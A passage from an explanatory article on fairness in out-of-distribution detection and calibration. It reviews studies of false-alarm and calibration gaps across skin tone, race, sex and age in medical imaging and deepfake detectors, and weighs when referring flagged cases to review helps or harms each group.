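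"Fundamental" seems too strong, because being rare in the whole dataset is different from being unusual for one's group. In the example, separate thresholds would flag 5% of each group. *FairOD* (2020) similarly aims for equal flag rates while keeping the order of the scores within each group. But separate thresholds require the system to know each person's group, and they would let through more unfamiliar inputs that resemble group B. Equal flag rates are also a questionable goal if real anomalies are more common in one group.

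Softmax confidence doesn't measure rarity directly. A network may assign low confidence to a rare group because it has learned little about it, in which case a detector based on confidence would refuse too many people. The network may also be wrong with high confidence, like the networks that missed blond men, and the detector would then refuse too few.

### Do detectors raise more false alarms for some groups?

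Few studies measure how often an OOD detector flags ordinary, familiar inputs from each group of people. One that comes close is by Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*. They trained a network on photographs of skin diseases and tested detectors on two diseases it had never seen, and on photographs taken with other equipment. Some of their AUROCs, in per cent, were:

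| Detector | Unfamiliar images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Dermatofibroma | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| Softmax confidence | Vascular lesions | 72.1 | 77.0 |
| Softmax confidence | Other equipment | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| ODIN | Dermatofibroma | 71.6 | 86.3 |
| ODIN | Vascular lesions | 64.0 | 89.4 |
| ODIN | Other equipment | 76.2 | 72.1 |

In 13 of 18 such comparisons, detection worked better on dark skin than on light skin. The results for the two unseen diseases are very uncertain, because the test set had only ten photographs of dermatofibroma on dark skin and nine of vascular lesions.

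Better detection on dark skin may be a sign of false alarms. Kim and colleagues suggest that the detectors may be flagging dark skin itself as unfamiliar, because the training data contain so little of it. A detector that flagged every photograph of dark skin would score very well on this test, since nearly all the familiar images show lighter skin, but it would also refuse every ordinary patient with dark skin. The study divided only the unfamiliar images by skin tone, so it can't show how often detectors wrongly refuse these patients.

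Newer benchmarks don't always report false-alarm rates for each group. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a collection of face images for research on fairness and distribution shift, evaluates OOD detection with AUROC and a similar overall measure, neither of which gives these rates.

*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) measures how often detectors raise false alarms by marking normal points in brain scans as abnormal. All the detectors tested did this more often in older people and in men. Changes in brain structure with age probably explain the higher rate in older people. The differences between groups were generally smaller for better detectors, so detection can improve while false alarm rates become more equal.

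### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Research on disease classifiers suggests that even computing AUROC separately for each group could miss unequal false-alarm rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models that detect diseases and other findings in chest X-rays, using data from two hospitals that recorded race. No model had a significant racial difference in AUROC within either hospital. But at one hospital, false-positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 models, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, they differed for 54 models, with a median gap of 6.

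A model can rank patients equally well within each group but give one group higher scores overall. With a shared threshold, it then produces more false positives in that group and usually finds more of its real cases too. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in 299 further models, including some trained on racially balanced data. They suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Confidence thresholds could have the same problem, although these models made diagnoses and did not detect unfamiliar images.

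Calibration doesn't rule out such differences either. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) examined a model that predicts whether an X-ray shows no abnormality. Its AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between Black and white patients. But at a fixed threshold, it wrongly cleared a larger share of the Black patients who had an abnormality, which is consistent with Chouldechova's equation.

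Measured differences in calibration can also be misleading, especially for small groups. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) found that, on many measures, calibration appeared better for light-skinned patients than for dark-skinned ones. But the test set had far fewer dark-skinned patients, and the paper calls the significant differences "spurious" because the comparison ignored sample size.

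Sampling noise inflates expected calibration error (ECE) on small test sets. If a perfectly calibrated network gives every diagnosis a confidence of 0.9, the average gap between confidence and measured accuracy is about 0.8 points with 1,000 patients and about 5 points with 25. An audit could therefore report six times as much miscalibration in the smaller group when neither group is miscalibrated. Comparing samples of equal size would remove this bias, but the result for 25 patients would still be imprecise.

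### Calibrating a deepfake detector for many kinds of face

A deepfake detector estimates the probability that an image or video of a face is fake. A false positive here is a genuine recording that the detector calls fake. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, cite an earlier detector that made this mistake for 14.0% of female subjects and 7.7% of male ones. Their method tries to improve calibration and fairness together without using anyone's sex or ethnicity:

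1. Take a trained detector and save its logit for each face.
2. Use a separate face-recognition network to describe the face with 512 numbers.
3. Train a small network on held-out examples to turn these numbers and the logit into a corrected logit, by minimising cross-entropy.

Unlike temperature scaling, this method can lower the detector's confidence on one kind of face and raise it on another, much as multicalibration does for a list of groups. For a detector based on Xception, it reduced ECE by 73% overall, by 65% for female faces and by 76% for male faces.

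Brown and Russell then compared error rates across 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity. The gaps below are the differences between the highest and lowest rates, in percentage points:

| Fakes in the test | Detector | Accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Gap in false positives | Gap in fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | MobileNetV3 | 92.9% → 95.8% | 91.7% → 94.0% | 5.7 → 5.4 | 15.8 → 14.9 |
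| Familiar kinds | Xception | 94.9% → 95.6% | 92.9% → 94.1% | 5.3 → 6.3 | 15.4 → 14.0 |
| A new kind | MobileNetV3 | 47.8% → 60.2% | 27.8% → 36.0% | 65.0 → 40.5 | 42.4 → 46.1 |
| A new kind | Xception | 41.4% → 63.9% | 31.2% → 42.0% | 34.6 → 41.2 | 23.7 → 55.2 |

On familiar kinds of fake, accuracy improved or stayed the same for all 14 groups with MobileNetV3 and for 13 with Xception. The method largely succeeded if fairness means helping the worst-off group without harming others. It made little difference to equalized odds, and Xception's gap in false positives grew slightly even though its calibration improved a great deal.

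The new kind of fake was a face manipulation absent from the training data for both the detector and the correction. Accuracy rose considerably, but the corrected detectors still had AUROCs of only 0.55 and 0.60, so they could barely distinguish real faces from fake ones. For Xception, both gaps widened. Like temperature scaling, the correction is limited by the quality of its held-out examples.

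### When refusal protects people and when it harms them

Whether refusal is good for group B depends on what happens next. In the original clinic example, with both groups calibrated, the number of people per 1,000 who end up with a right diagnosis could be:

| What happens to refused cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic uses the network's answer anyway | 880 | 775 |
| A specialist decides and is right 90% of the time | 940 | 925 |
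| A rushed reviewer decides and is right 50% of the time | 860 | 725 |
| Nobody makes a diagnosis | 760 | 475 |

With a good specialist, group B, which the clinic refuses more often, gains the most, and the gap between the groups almost disappears. Requiring the clinic to refuse both groups equally often would reduce that benefit. With the rushed reviewer, both groups do worse than if the clinic had used the network for everyone, and group B loses more. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more than 60% of the time, which is the network's accuracy on these cases. Even good review may mean a longer wait, and group B would bear more of the delay.

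Some triage systems already refer uncertain cases to human experts, a step that Bernhardt and colleagues describe as a safeguard for medical image classifiers. But they also cite evidence that a model's wrong predictions can mislead human readers, including experts. A specialist who sees the network's low-confidence answer may therefore do worse than one who examines the scan without seeing it.

If the hospital adds the refused scans to its training data, the model could make fewer errors on group B's scans and refuse fewer of them.

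Outside medicine, people who are flagged often get something less helpful than a referral to a specialist. *Fair Outlier Detection* gives the examples of a driver who gets a higher insurance quote because of unusual travel patterns, and a social media user whom moderators scrutinise more because of unusual behaviour. These people are worse off as soon as the system flags them, even if a reviewer later finds nothing wrong.
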